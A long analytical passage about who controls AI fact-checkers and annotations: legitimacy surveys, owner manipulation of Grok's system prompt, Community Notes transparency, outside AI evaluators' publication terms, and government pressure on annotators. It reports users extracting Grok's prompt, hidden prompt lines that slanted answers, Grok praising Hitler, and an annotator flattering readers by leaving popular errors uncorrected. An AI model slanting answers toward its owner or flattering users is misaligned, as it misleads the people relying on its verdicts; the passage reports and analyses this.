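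The last column is relevant to implied truth. When software checks every answer, readers are right to find a missing flag reassuring, because the risk falls from 2% to about 0.2%. If the second checker examined only a tenth of the answers, the risk in an unflagged answer would still be 1.8%, so a missing flag would give readers almost no reason to be reassured.

A developer can also choose where to use a checker. The study of chatbots before the 2026 midterms found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. At that rate, even the first checker's flags would be right about 74% of the time. A checker that is too unreliable to use in every conversation may still be useful for questions about ballot deadlines.

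### Whose verdicts people accept

People may respond to a label and still deny that its author had any right to apply it. In 2023, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues asked 3,000 Americans to rate imaginary panels that decide whether online content is "harmfully misleading" (*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, 2025). Participants had to suppose that they disagreed with the panel's decision, since acceptance is only tested when people dislike the result. Five questions about trust, fairness and authority produced a legitimacy score from 1 to 7.

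| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

Lay panels were more acceptable when they had 30 members instead of three, when members had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when members could discuss the case. Increasing the size further, to 3,000, did not help. With all three changes, both the representative and the balanced panels scored about 4.2, level with subject experts who worked without discussion.

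The parties differed mainly over experts. Republicans rated expert panels lower than Democrats did, but still above basic lay panels. When lay panels were larger, tested for knowledge and allowed to discuss, Republicans preferred them to the best expert panels, while Democrats still preferred the experts. Independents rated the two about equally (4.01 for the lay panels and 3.98 for the experts). Adding members and a knowledge test made lay panels more acceptable to both parties. However, the larger size helped more with Democrats, and the test did not clearly help politically balanced panels with Republicans. Martel and colleagues conclude that Republicans object more to who the experts are than to expertise itself, which fits the complaint that newsrooms employ very few Republicans.

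The survey gives little support to the view that the public prefers crowds to fact-checkers. X's raters are platform users who volunteer, take no knowledge test and rate notes separately, so they resemble the lay panel that people accepted least. But bridging requires agreement across political camps, a requirement the survey did not describe. In Twitter's own tests, bridging made notes more helpful to Republicans in particular.

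Comparisons of actual labels are inconclusive. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), by Benjamin Horne, cites an experiment in which labels from fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more than labels from news media, the public or AI. But according to He and colleagues, Horne's own experiments found that AI labels worked best on people with little trust in news organisations. Augenstein and colleagues point out that crowd notes usually supply context, while expert labels have often given a verdict or interrupted the reader, and that fact-checkers could adopt the gentler style. To separate trust in the source from liking for the label's format, an experiment would have to show the same words attributed to different sources.

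Surveys suggest that AI checkers start with low acceptance. Stanford HAI describes an earlier study of Facebook's moderation in which participants judged algorithms the most impartial option but considered expert panels more legitimate. These surveys asked about algorithms in general, and people who now use chatbots every day may feel differently.

In the second experiment by He and colleagues, people chose between a chatbot that searched left-leaning news outlets and one that searched right-leaning outlets. Most liberals (88.8%) and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the one that matched their politics. But in the first experiment, where everyone had to use both, political distance from the chatbot made little difference to how much people changed their ratings, except for true headlines that were far from their own politics. People seem to prefer a checker from their own side but to be influenced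 by either, which makes a partisan checker that is often wrong more dangerous than its reputation suggests.

### When accuracy and acceptance pull apart

Suppose a developer can hire an accurate checker that most users distrust, or a less accurate one that they like. Martel and Rand's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. If a label reduces belief in a falsehood by 12.9% among distrustful readers and 27.6% among average ones, a distrusted checker that catches 90% of errors reduces false belief as much as an ordinarily trusted one that catches 42%. The accurate checker is therefore more effective unless its rival catches nearly half as many errors. Accuracy matters even more because readers also follow labels that wrongly flag true claims.

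That calculation holds only if the distrusted checker stays in use. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme after years of complaints about bias. Users can also switch off an annotation tool or move to a chatbot that flatters them. Acceptance therefore matters even to somebody who cares only about accuracy, because a checker can't correct errors once it has been shut down or switched off.

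But an annotator can gain acceptance by agreeing with its readers. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* describes an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. Matching what the user wanted raised the perceived legitimacy of a decision more consistently than any other factor. An annotator that tried to maximise its approval ratings would learn to leave popular mistakes uncorrected.

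Accuracy should take priority over acceptance in a note about the ballot deadline. If one party's supporters believe that late ballots count, many of them will reject a correct note and the institution behind it, but without the note, some of them could send their ballots too late to be counted. The annotator can make the note easier to accept, without changing its content, by quoting the law and linking to the election office.

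For the wage claim, acceptance deserves more weight, because expertise alone does not settle how to summarise disputed evidence. A large, mixed panel could judge whether the wording treats the competing findings fairly, but it should not be able to remove a well-supported finding because one side dislikes it. Martel and colleagues' survey suggests that people will accept such a panel even when they disagree with it, although no respondents were subject to its decisions.

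## Owners and funders: how control of the system becomes control of the notes

A developer that pays for a panel like that and promises not to change its verdicts, as Meta promised its fact-checkers, can still influence most of what readers see. If the budget is small, the panel may check national election dates but never reach the state rule in Statement A, where the chatbot gave a voter the wrong ballot deadline. If the developer appoints economists from one camp, it can guess what they will write about Statement B, that immigration lowers native workers' wages. The developer also controls the panel's access to the logs, and its engineers maintain the code that matches notes to answers and sets how prominently the notes appear. It can also end the arrangement, as Meta did in the United States.

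An owner can also control an AI checker through the instructions it runs on. A human fact-checker told to leave a subject alone can argue, resign or call a reporter, but a model will usually follow the instruction. That instruction may be a single sentence in a file that outsiders never see, and the change reaches every user within minutes.

### Grok's instructions

Grok is the best-documented example. Elon Musk controls both xAI, which develops Grok, and X, where people ask it for verdicts. In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. The line excluded evidence from the start rather than dictating a conclusion, so a user who asked who spread the most misinformation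 on X would have received what looked like a researched answer.

On 14 May Grok's replies began to include mentions of "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about other things, such as a baseball player's pay. Some replies included the claim that Grok's creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. Musk had made similar claims about attacks on white farmers for years. The next day xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require a review of changes and monitor answers around the clock.

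The changes that followed came from the company's leadership. In June a user asked Grok whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly, which agreed with most published counts of deaths. Musk called the answer a "major fail", accused Grok of parroting legacy media and said he was working on it. In early July xAI added lines to the published prompt telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about "politically incorrect" claims.

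xAI's apology, four days later, gave a different cause. It said a code update had revived old instructions for about 16 hours. These included one telling the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering. By this account, Grok had been running on instructions that were missing from the current public file. xAI had published the prompt as one of its remedies after the May incident, but someone who read that file carefully on 7 July would have had no warning.

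An owner's views may influence a model's answers without any instruction from the owner. That same week the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, and saw it search X for Musk's posts on the subject without being instructed to in the prompt. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinion, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. The company then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

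In *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times measured the overall effect of the updates by comparing successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions written by NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. One change was unusually easy to trace to Musk. Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fed by misinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic" response and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's longstanding concerns.

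Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires evidence of intent and action. Such evidence is rare, but Musk's public posts provide it. There is no such evidence for the February and May changes, and xAI may be right that employees acted alone. Either way, users had little protection, because one person could evidently change a checker's answers for everyone who used it.

Musk's control also had limits. Some of Grok's answers moved in the opposite direction from the one he wanted, and Renault and colleagues found that in 2025 it still rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. Shifting a model's whole outlook seems difficult because the model learned it from an enormous body of text. Changing what a model says about one subject is much easier, and would barely affect its score on a general test of bias. Anthropic's even-handedness test, for example, covers 150 topics,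 so slanting every answer about one of them would typically lower the model's score by about 0.7 percentage points.

People noticed the known cases because Grok revealed its prompt, changed the subject absurdly or praised Hitler. A subtler instruction, such as one to prefer a particular think tank's wage studies, might have lasted for months. An outside group could help detect such instructions by asking Grok the same few hundred questions every day and publishing any sudden changes in its answers. The group would miss changes on subjects its questions didn't cover, and an owner who recognised its accounts could exempt them from the instruction.

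The owner's explanations are hard to check as well. In November 2025, when Grok rated Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, Musk said users had manipulated it with adversarial prompts. His explanation was plausible, but only xAI had the records needed to check it.

xAI now also controls some of the reference material. In October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, cite a finding from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, that Grok now submits most requests to edit it. They add that Grokipedia had quoted Grok's chats with X users more than 1,000 times. A reader who checks one of Grok's verdicts against Grokipedia may therefore be checking it against Grok's own output.

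### A system without an override button

Community Notes has the same owner, but Baxter and colleagues said in 2024 that X had no button for promoting or demoting a note: "We either take the entire system down, or it's running." The only exception is for notes that break the platform's rules. If a note is bad, the team would rather fix the algorithm than change the note.

This rule discourages interference, because an owner who dislikes a note must either put up with it or publicly switch off a popular feature. In February 2025, after notes contradicted claims about the Ukrainian president's popularity, Musk complained that the programme was being "gamed by governments & legacy media", as quoted by Indicator. He said he would fix it, but the programme kept running.

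Outsiders can check much of the promise by rerunning the published code. The team kept likes and other engagement data out of the algorithm so that it would run entirely on public data. If someone at X secretly hid a note that qualified to be shown, the rerun would list it as helpful, but the note would be missing from the post.

However, a rerun relies on the ratings file X releases. If X left out genuine ratings, outsiders would reproduce the distorted result exactly, and only the people whose ratings were missing might notice. The files also include only notes that somebody has proposed, so they omit the posts that X's own note-writing bots passed over. They don't show whether X shows annotated posts to fewer people or places the notes where readers overlook them. Outsiders also can't see the settings on X's servers and can only infer them from the results.

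X also sometimes pauses its data releases without explanation, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis, who run a public tracker of AI-written notes. When they wrote on 13 February 2026, the latest data were from 7 February. A gap of that length in the week before an election would leave nobody outside X able to check which notes the system had approved. Meta and TikTok publish no comparable data for their own versions of the system, so their users have to trust the companies even more.

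The promise also covers only individual notes, and X can change the rules for all of them whenever it likes. In the simplified example used earlier, the correction of Statement A scored 0.55 and the cautious note on Statement B scored 0.425. If X raised the threshold from 0.40 to 0.45, the note on Statement B would be hidden and the correction of Statement A would stay, without anyone overriding a verdict. Critics could see the change in the public code and object to it, but they couldn't block it.

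Such a change would also affect who keeps volunteering. Indicator compared contributors whose first note scored just above or just below the threshold and found that publication made them 5% more likely to write another. In 2024 the most prolific 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, so suspending a few hundred accounts for ordinary rule violations could noticeably change what the system produces. Anyone reading the files could see that those authors had stopped writing, but not why.

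X's transparency therefore protects well against secret tampering with a particular verdict, and better than any other large platform does. It protects much less well against an owner who openly changes the rules or deprives the system of contributors. X could partly address this weakness by announcing rule changes a few weeks in advance and having an outside body confirm that the published ratings are complete.

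### A lawsuit that led to an advisory role

Sometimes a company lets someone else influence its system. Robby Starbuck is an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In August 2024 he discovered that Meta's AI was generating the false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He complained to Meta, but the claim resurfaced, and in April 2025 he sued for more than $5 million. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and admitted that the company's fix had not solved the underlying problem.

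They settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, they said Meta had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias since it began talking to him. They did not disclose whether Meta paid him.

Supporters of the settlement can point to a serious wrong. Meta's product had generated false claims that a man took part in a riot, and it kept doing so after he complained. People can lose work and friends over such claims. Someone harmed by these errors may notice failures that engineers miss. Since few people at large technology companies share his politics, his advice might also have helped Meta correct problems that its staff overlooked.

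Critics can reply that the remedy didn't match the injury. The false statement about Starbuck was a factual error, like the deadline in Statement A. It called for a correction, perhaps compensation, and a quick way for others to report similar mistakes. Advice on political bias concerns questions like Statement B, and Starbuck is a committed participant in debates over those. Progressive activists whom the chatbot had never defamed didn't get the advisory role, and neither did the many people it may have defamed who couldn't afford to sue.

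The critics have the better argument about Starbuck's advisory role, but not about the lawsuit. Meta was right to settle a strong complaint, and it could have consulted Starbuck along with people who disagree with him. Giving one litigant a private advisory role makes influence over political answers depend on the ability to threaten the company. Meta had already said in April 2025, before he sued, that leading language models leaned left and that it wanted to change this in its own. Without a record of his advice, nobody outside Meta can tell which changes he caused, if any. Meta could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing his recommendations and its replies.

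### Contracts that protect paid outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently had to decide how much freedom to give outside evaluators who work in their offices. These evaluators test models for dangerous behaviour and do not annotate answers, but their contracts deal with the same problem, which is that a company controls the evidence against it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies were meanwhile seeking significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Reuters story's two sources,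 these demands lasted until at least 5 October. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October. It reports that Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out the publication terms, under which Anthropic gave up any veto but could still require redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared a month later and covers METR and three other organisations.

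| | METR at Anthropic, older terms | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI's assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Over the whole review | None over findings | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Any part | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential material |
| Access | One internal risk report | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed for each project |

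Anthropic cut less under the older terms, although those terms look worse for METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

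The most likely reason is that the reviewers had seen only one report, whereas the later team had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A company that gives evaluators more access can truthfully say it is more open even as readers see a smaller share of the evidence. METR's most valuable protection was therefore its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so that readers at least knew what they were taking on trust.

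On 4 December Anthropic declined to give a British House of Commons committee the unredacted report. The committee's chair, Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that commercial secrecy might justify withholding material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

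OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, includes something close to what the committee wants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI supplies computing power and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

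Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

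Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For example, none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The critics are right that the access falls short of what Altman promised. But OpenAI's terms on publication are in some respects as good as Anthropic's, and the route to a board committee is a useful addition.

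### What a paid annotator should ask for

Some of these protections would suit an outside team that annotates a chatbot's answers. The team should have the right to disclose what data it requested and what the developer refused to provide, and to send its complete findings to someone other than the managers whose product it judges. It should also choose its own staff, subject only to checks for security and conflicts of interest.

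There is little reason to let a developer redact notes on its chatbot's answers. A note telling a voter that ballots must arrive before the polls close contains no trade secret, and the voter already has the chatbot's answer, so the developer has no good reason to review notes before they appear. Annotators risk revealing secrets or private conversations only when they publish error rates from company logs or describe how a model works, and a narrow list of permitted redactions could cover those reports.

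Delay is more harmful to notes than to evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. If evaluators find a way around a model's safeguards, this delay protects the public. But if annotators find that a model is giving the wrong ballot deadline, more voters will rely on it while the developer prepares a fix. The note should appear immediately and stay until the answer is corrected.

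Unpaid work is also a poor model for annotation. Transluce's first project lasts six weeks, but chatbots answer questions every day, so their annotators need a permanent income. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including through funding. Public money would make a checker less dependent on the developer, but governments have their own interest in what the notes contain.

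## Governments as a source of pressure and as annotators

A government can try to influence annotations by pressing companies to flag more statements, punishing people who flag statements it favours, or writing the notes itself. In the United States, critics accuse the Biden administration of pressing platforms and the second Trump administration of punishing annotators. Singapore's ministers write notes, and India's government tried to give its own fact-checkers legal power over platforms.

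These disputes mostly concern posts and news sites. But a few companies produce most chatbot answers, and officials can threaten a few companies more easily than millions of speakers. Federal purchasing rules on AI neutrality already give the US government some leverage over developers.

### Pressure to flag more

In May 2022 the states of Missouri and Louisiana sued President Biden and many federal officials. Several individuals joined them, including the scientists Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, who had opposed lockdowns, and Jim Hoft, who runs the conservative website Gateway Pundit. The plaintiffs alleged that officials had coerced social media companies into suppressing posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. The companies had put warning labels on some posts and deleted others, so the case was partly about annotation.

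Some of the officials' contacts with platforms were hard to object to. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used to forward election officials' reports of false voting information to platforms. A platform might have learned this way of a post repeating Statement A, the wrong ballot deadline. Other contacts were more threatening, as when White House staff sent angry messages about vaccine posts while the administration talked publicly about reviewing the law that shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users write.

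In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, in Louisiana, ordered much of the government to stop pressing platforms to remove posts. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that officials had probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), without deciding whether the officials had acted lawfully. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the claim, because they had not shown that the government was responsible for the harm they feared. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun doing so before many of the officials' contacts with them.

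After the case returned to Doughty's court, President Trump took office again and, on his first day, issued an order accusing his predecessor of censorship, so the plaintiffs were now suing a government that agreed with them. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff left the case to take jobs in the federal health department, which they had been suing. The remaining parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* records that Doughty also signed it.

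The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* lasts ten years but is much narrower than the lawsuit.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | The Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, CISA | The White House, the FBI and all others |
| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn, YouTube | TikTok, chatbots and all others |
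| Accounts | The plaintiffs', including official accounts of the two states | Everybody else's |
| Conduct | Threatening to punish a platform unless it removes or suppresses protected speech; directing or vetoing its moderation decisions | Giving platforms information they are free to ignore; calling a post wrong without a threat |

The ban on threats does not mention labels. An official who threatened a platform to get a warning added might still break the rule against directing moderation decisions, but the wording is open to dispute. Enforcement is also weak. The plaintiffs must give an agency 15 business days to fix a violation before suing, and the judge can only order the agency to withdraw the offending statement and declare it void.

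The two sides disagree about what the settlement proves. In a Justice Department statement (2026), Attorney General Pamela Bondi said the Biden administration had coerced companies to stifle speech it disapproved of. The plaintiffs can cite the officials' messages and two lower courts that found their case convincing. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board, which MTSU quotes, praised the decree as an example that future litigants can use against a bullying government.

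Defenders of the Biden officials reply that no court held a trial, that the Supreme Court threw out the only injunction, and that the decree disclaims any admission about the facts. They also argue that officials may try to persuade companies during a pandemic, and that the companies often refused. Both sides can cite Mark Zuckerberg's August 2024 letter to Congress, in which he wrote that senior officials had repeatedly pressured Meta for months over Covid posts, but that the decisions to take posts down were Meta's own.

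The decree is poor evidence of what happened in 2021, because neither side that signed it had a political reason to defend the officials. The messages are better evidence and show heavy pressure, but they do not establish which labels or deletions would not have happened without it. The decree is most useful for distinguishing between informing and threatening. For example, an election office can tell a platform or developer that a ballot deadline is wrong, and the company can check the law and decide for itself.

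Two of the plaintiffs, Hoft and the Louisiana activist Jill Hines, also sued disinformation researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere in 2023, alleging that the researchers had helped the government censor people. The defendants included Renée DiResta, who later studied the deadlocked notes on the Los Angeles mayoral election. The suit was dismissed, but researchers had to spend time and money defending themselves.

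### Punishment for flagging

NewsGuard gives news sources a reliability score out of 100. Its journalists apply nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. People who install its browser extension see the scores next to links in search results and social media feeds. Advertisers also buy the ratings, because automated campaigns place their ads on tens of thousands of sites, more than advertisers can check themselves.

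Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, has campaigned against NewsGuard for years. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) answers that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and that the conservative Daily Caller scores higher than the liberal Daily Kos. These comparisons show that NewsGuard doesn't mark down every conservative outlet, but they don't rule out a smaller bias.

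Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, sided with Newsmax in November 2024, when he wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Trump made him chairman two months later. In an April 2025 interview that NewsGuard quotes, Ferguson said regulators can audit and investigate a company and "cost you a lot of money", so that obeying becomes the easiest course. NewsGuard believes he was describing his own plans.

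On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It had 31 parts and asked for material going back to the company's founding in 2018, including its rating methods, customers, communications and finances. NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages. In its written complaint, the company put the legal cost at nearly 30% of its revenue from services for advertisers. Its lawyer later gave a judge a similar percentage, but of total revenue, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. The figure in the complaint is probably more reliable.

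A month after the demand, the FTC approved a $13.5 billion merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that the combined company would not steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax and others told the FTC that this wording might not go far enough. The final order of September 2025 defined such viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on whether a publisher meets journalistic standards. It kept an exception for individual advertisers that expressly ask for such steering (FTC, 2025).

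NewsGuard calls this a blacklist. Omnicom can no longer use NewsGuard's ratings by default, however accurate they are, and has to wait for each client to ask for them. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that both the condition and the demand were retaliation for its journalism.

### The FTC's case

The FTC says it was policing collusion. Its complaint alleges that from 2018 the largest advertising agencies worked through trade associations to agree on a common "Brand Safety Floor" aimed at misinformation, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's Office's *Nebraska Joins FTC and Coalition of States to Restore Competition*. When agencies compete, as they are supposed to, a website that one agency avoids can still get advertisements through another. If they all follow the same list, the website loses that option, and advertisers can no longer choose an agency with looser or stricter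 standards.

NewsGuard had asked the FTC to cancel the demand. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson replied that 17 such demands were outstanding and some had gone to advertising agencies and trade associations that had published nothing like NewsGuard's ratings. He argued that the FTC would therefore have investigated the company whatever it had written. The merger condition did not name NewsGuard and applied equally to its competitors. Ferguson added that NewsGuard had not alleged any change in its speech and that his earlier remarks showed an enforcement priority, not a grudge.

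The collusion theory is reasonable, but no court has tested it at trial. UPI reported that three more agencies, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, settled in April 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. Havas followed, which put all six of the largest agencies under similar orders, according to the FTC.

Ferguson's reply to the charge of retaliation is weaker. The recipients included other organisations that rate or criticise the media, so dislike of such work could explain much of the list just as well as an antitrust inquiry could. He was also ruling on a complaint about his own motives.

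The remedy causes the most concern because the FTC's orders restrict advertising agencies acting alone as well as agreements between them. The FTC could have banned only agreements on a shared list and left each agency free to buy whatever ratings it liked. The orders also treat a judgement about whether reporting is true as a political viewpoint. If NewsGuard marked down a site for inventing the results of a study on immigration and wages, that judgement would count as a viewpoint on a politically contested fact, even though anyone could check it against the study.

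The FTC's proposed policy on AI assumes that officials can recognise and enforce accuracy. It is hard to see why a rating company's judgement about accuracy should count as ideology if the FTC's counts as consumer protection.

The case for capture is also stronger here than in the New York governor's veto of the AI warning bill. Newsmax, which had a poor rating, asked the FTC for tougher restrictions on its critic's customers and got them. But agencies often revise orders after public comments, and the FTC had an antitrust reason that didn't depend on Newsmax. A court would need more evidence of intent before treating that reason as a pretext.

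### The demand withdrawn and the appeal

On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand, saying the new settlements had resolved the issues behind it. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made its position worse because more agencies now had to follow the Omnicom terms. Judge Dabney Friedrich soon afterwards denied a preliminary injunction. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* quotes NewsGuard's lawyer as saying the judge found no proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm a later judgment could not repair. NewsGuard may ask again, and the ruling did not decide whether the FTC had retaliated.

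Harm was also the main subject when the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case in October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. In February, NewsGuard's lawyer told Friedrich that advertising companies had backed out of contracts and that NewsGuard had stopped publishing some reports on domestic misinformation. In the March order refusing to cancel the demand, Ferguson nevertheless wrote that the demand had apparently not affected NewsGuard's speech. If the lawyer's account is right, he was wrong. NewsGuard still has to connect those losses to the FTC and show why money could not make up for them.

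Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, had more success with a similar complaint. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements for major brands had appeared next to antisemitic posts on X. Elon Musk sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations, which courts blocked. Media Matters received a demand from the FTC on the same day NewsGuard did. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand to Media Matters in August 2025 as probable retaliation.

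The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that ruling, and the court refused by two votes to one in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The majority relied on facts that the FTC had not disputed at that stage: two years of almost continuous legal attacks after one article, hostile remarks by officials, and the FTC's failure to explain in its demand which law Media Matters might have broken. To show harm, Media Matters also provided sworn statements that former partners had stopped communicating with it and that its editors had held back from reporting on the Omnicom condition. The judges stressed that the decision was preliminary and the facts unusual.

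NewsGuard could not point to a single article that had prompted the investigation, and it had a harder time proving harm. An annotator that publishes thousands of routine ratings may therefore have less protection in practice than one that publishes a single controversial report, though it may be just as exposed to pressure.

The FTC withdrew both demands on the same day, along with one sent to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rates news sites. *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026) reports that appeal judges had "torn into" the FTC's lawyer over Media Matters three days before the withdrawal. The advertising settlements came out the day before it, so the timing fits both the FTC's explanation and the suspicion that it wanted to avoid a damaging precedent. Media Matters (2026) announced in May that the FTC had promised never to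 send it a substantially similar demand, but NewsGuard has reported no such promise.

The US government has also used immigration law. In December 2025 the State Department barred several Europeans, including Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, from the country over what it called censorship of Americans. A coalition of researchers challenged the underlying policy. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a judge temporarily blocked the policy in July 2026, finding that the coalition would probably show that it unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation. Fact-checking and moderation are international professions, so a visa rule can influence who is willing to do the work even if no official changes a note.

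Courts have restrained most of these efforts, but usually after months or years. NewsGuard had to pay its lawyers whether or not the FTC had a case. A small organisation that annotated chatbot answers might drop a contested subject long before a court could protect it, and readers would never know which notes it had left unwritten.

### When ministers write the notes

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets any government minister order a correction after concluding that somebody has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and that acting is in the public interest. The usual order, a correction direction, leaves the statement online but requires the person who made it to add a notice saying that it is false, normally with a link to the government's account of the facts. Ministers can also order platforms to show the correction to everyone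 who saw the statement, or to block the statement. Ignoring a direction is a crime that carries up to a year in prison for an individual.

Anyone who objects must first ask the minister to cancel the direction and can then appeal to the High Court. The court can overturn it if the person didn't communicate the statement, the statement was true or an opinion, or compliance is technically impossible. The notice normally stays up in the meantime. During election campaigns, senior civil servants exercise the power in place of ministers. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the officials still depend on the government they serve.

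Ministers have used the law in several dozen cases. The first four, in late 2019, involved two opposition politicians, an opposition party and a website critical of the government. Many later directions concerned rumours about Covid-19. News organisations have also received directions. In December 2024 Bloomberg had to put a notice on an article about luxury house sales, but said it stood by its reporting.

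One early direction raised much the same problem as Statement B, the claim that immigration lowers native workers' wages. The Singapore Democratic Party had argued for limits on hiring foreigners and claimed that redundancies among local professionals were rising. The minister for manpower, whose department was responsible for employment policy, ordered the party to post corrections based on the department's own figures. In 2021 Singapore's highest court set aside part of the order but upheld most of it.

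The government argues that a correction is milder than deletion because readers can see both the claim and the reply. That is a real advantage over blocking. The minister may often be right, and has access to better data than most speakers. But an opposition party can't order a minister to post a correction, so the law gives only one side of a dispute the power to annotate the other. That makes it partisan in its structure, even if every note is accurate.

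The statute might cover chatbot answers, because it applies to words made available over the internet to even one user in Singapore. A private conversation is therefore not automatically exempt. It is hard to say who communicated a chatbot's statement. A minister would probably have to argue that the developer did, although nobody at the company chose the words. The well-known directions all concern posts and articles by people, and the courts do not seem to have settled the question.

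### India's fact-check unit

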